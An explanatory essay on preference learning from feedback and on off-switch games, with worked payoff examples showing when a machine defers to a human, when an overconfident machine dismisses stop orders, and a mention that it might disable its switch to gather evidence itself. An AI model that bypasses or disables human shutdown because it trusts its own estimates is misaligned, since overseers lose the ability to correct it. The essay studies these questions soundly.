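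A demonstration rules out more possibilities about what a person wants than a comparison does, because it contains many choices. A demonstration of five moves, each in one of four directions, can carry up to 10 bits, while one comparison carries at most 1 bit. Counting each as one piece of feedback therefore favours demonstrations, which may also take more effort to give.

With unlimited feedback, the order changes and comparisons leave the least uncertainty. A demonstration shows that the best route beats the alternatives, but not how two bad routes compare. For example, a teacher who always takes a dry, short path never reveals whether she would choose mud or a long detour if that path were blocked. Comparisons can cover every pair of routes, so they include everything the other kinds of feedback could reveal. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave less uncertainty as long as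 at least one comparison adds something the other kinds leave open. They didn't observe comparisons overtaking demonstrations in the measurements.

The setting also limits what feedback can reveal. If a grid contains no mud, even unlimited feedback there teaches the learner nothing about mud. Teaching in several well-chosen grids solved this, but stops needed more grids than the other kinds of feedback. In a world with lava, the researchers' method used 12 grids on average with stops and 5.5 with demonstrations.

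Stops aren't always the least useful feedback, though. When the researchers chose feedback at random in the lava world, stops taught the learner more than comparisons did. Stops tended to happen just before the learner entered the lava, which mattered most, while the two random routes in a comparison rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. All these results assume that the teacher never makes a mistake.

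### An order as evidence

Stopping a machine differs from giving it other feedback because the machine may be able to prevent it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine whose goal is to help someone would leave its off switch working. They assumed that people can't write down exactly what they want, so the machine is uncertain about U, the value of its planned action to the person.

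*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Being off is worth zero, and the action is worth a random amount, U, to the person. Only the person sees U, so their decision carries information that the machine lacks.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of U under the machine's beliefs. Without the person's help, the machine can do no better than max(E[U], 0). A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

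E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is 6 − 8 = −2, so a machine on its own would switch itself off and get zero. A perfect judge allows the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring to the judge has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 6 more than the machine would get on its own.

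Now suppose the judge errs 10 per cent of the time. She allows a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, so the machine should still defer.

A machine that is 99 per cent sure of +10 reaches a different decision:

| Machine's belief | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
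|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

The confident machine expects to lose 0.81 by waiting for the judge who sometimes errs. After an order to stop, it would still think the action 92 per cent likely to be good, with an average value of 7.5, so it expects most such orders to be mistakes. An order that wouldn't change what the machine does has no value as information. With these payoffs and this judge, the machine does best to defer if its confidence that the action is worth +10 is between about 18 and 95 per cent. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it, it acts without asking.

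Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic judge, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. P(overruled) is the probability that the person goes against the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the true value. If the switch went off at random, for example because of a lightning strike, π′ would be zero and only the loss from the second term would remain. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch.

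A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. If an action has a 99 per cent chance of being good and the machine estimates 60 per cent, it waits for the imperfect judge and gets 8.89 on average, instead of the 9.7 it would get by acting without waiting. In the calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

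### When the machine is sure and wrong

The value of deferring depends on the machine's beliefs, which can be wrong. Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2018, in work that drops the assumption that human and machine have exactly the same payoffs. Suppose a design mistake makes the machine assign a 99 per cent probability to a payoff of +10 rather than −20, when the evidence supports only 60 per cent. It calculates an expected payoff of 9.7 from acting at once, but the true average is −2. Waiting for the judge who errs 10 per cent of the time would average 4.6.

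The machine can't discover the mistake by repeating the calculation, because it would use the same beliefs. A person's objection is most useful in this situation, but the machine's misplaced confidence leads it to dismiss the objection as an error. If the machine were completely certain, it would expect to lose by deferring to anyone who might wrongly overrule it, and to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect judge.

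Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another way the machine can lose its reason to defer. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only evidence about U. If other evidence were available, the machine might do better to disable the switch, gather that evidence and decide for itself.

### When each side sees different things

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has a program that deletes files. The program is either legacy code or modern code, and the user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant sees only the type of code and the user sees only the version. Running the program is worth:

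| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to allow the program on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user's rule stays the same and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best possible result without further communication, so even an assistant that serves a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking her. A user who knows the assistant's policy can also infer from the question that the code is modern.

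If the user already knows everything the assistant could tell her about the situation, the assistant can always defer without loss. Giving the user more information therefore seems likely to make the assistant defer more, but it can have the opposite effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two types of code, A and B, the values are:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
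| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A user who sees only the first digit of the version can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Under the best policy, the assistant always asks and she allows the program only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, she can allow code B on 1.1 and 2.0 and stop it on 1.0, where its payoff would be -5. She has to know that the code is B to do this, so the assistant asks only about B and runs A immediately. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now defers in half the cases instead of all.

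Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. In games with a fully rational user, more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. The user therefore loses nothing when the assistant bypasses her, as long as it shares her goals.

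### Stopping a machine without informing it

In the off-switch game, an order has value only through its effect on the machine's decision. People also want an off switch so that they can prevent harm when a machine misbehaves, whether or not the machine learns anything from being stopped. In that case, the value of the switch depends on what people believe about the machine's action, which may differ from what the machine believes.

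Suppose a machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to its action being worth +10 rather than −20, while the people responsible for it put the probability at 60 per cent. If the machine can ignore them, they expect it to act, and by their estimate the expected value is −2. If they have a switch that works whatever probability the machine assigns, and their judge errs 10 per cent of the time, the expected value rises to 4.6. The switch is therefore worth 6.6 to them. Under the machine's probabilities, leaving the decision to the same judge would lower the expected value by 0.81.

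A designer can even try to keep the machine from learning anything from a stop. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work treats an interruption as temporarily forcing the machine to behave differently. If there are limits on how often interruptions happen, some learning methods still arrive at the best behaviour for their given reward, as if nobody had interrupted them. The stop then gives the machine no information about what people want, but it still prevents the action.
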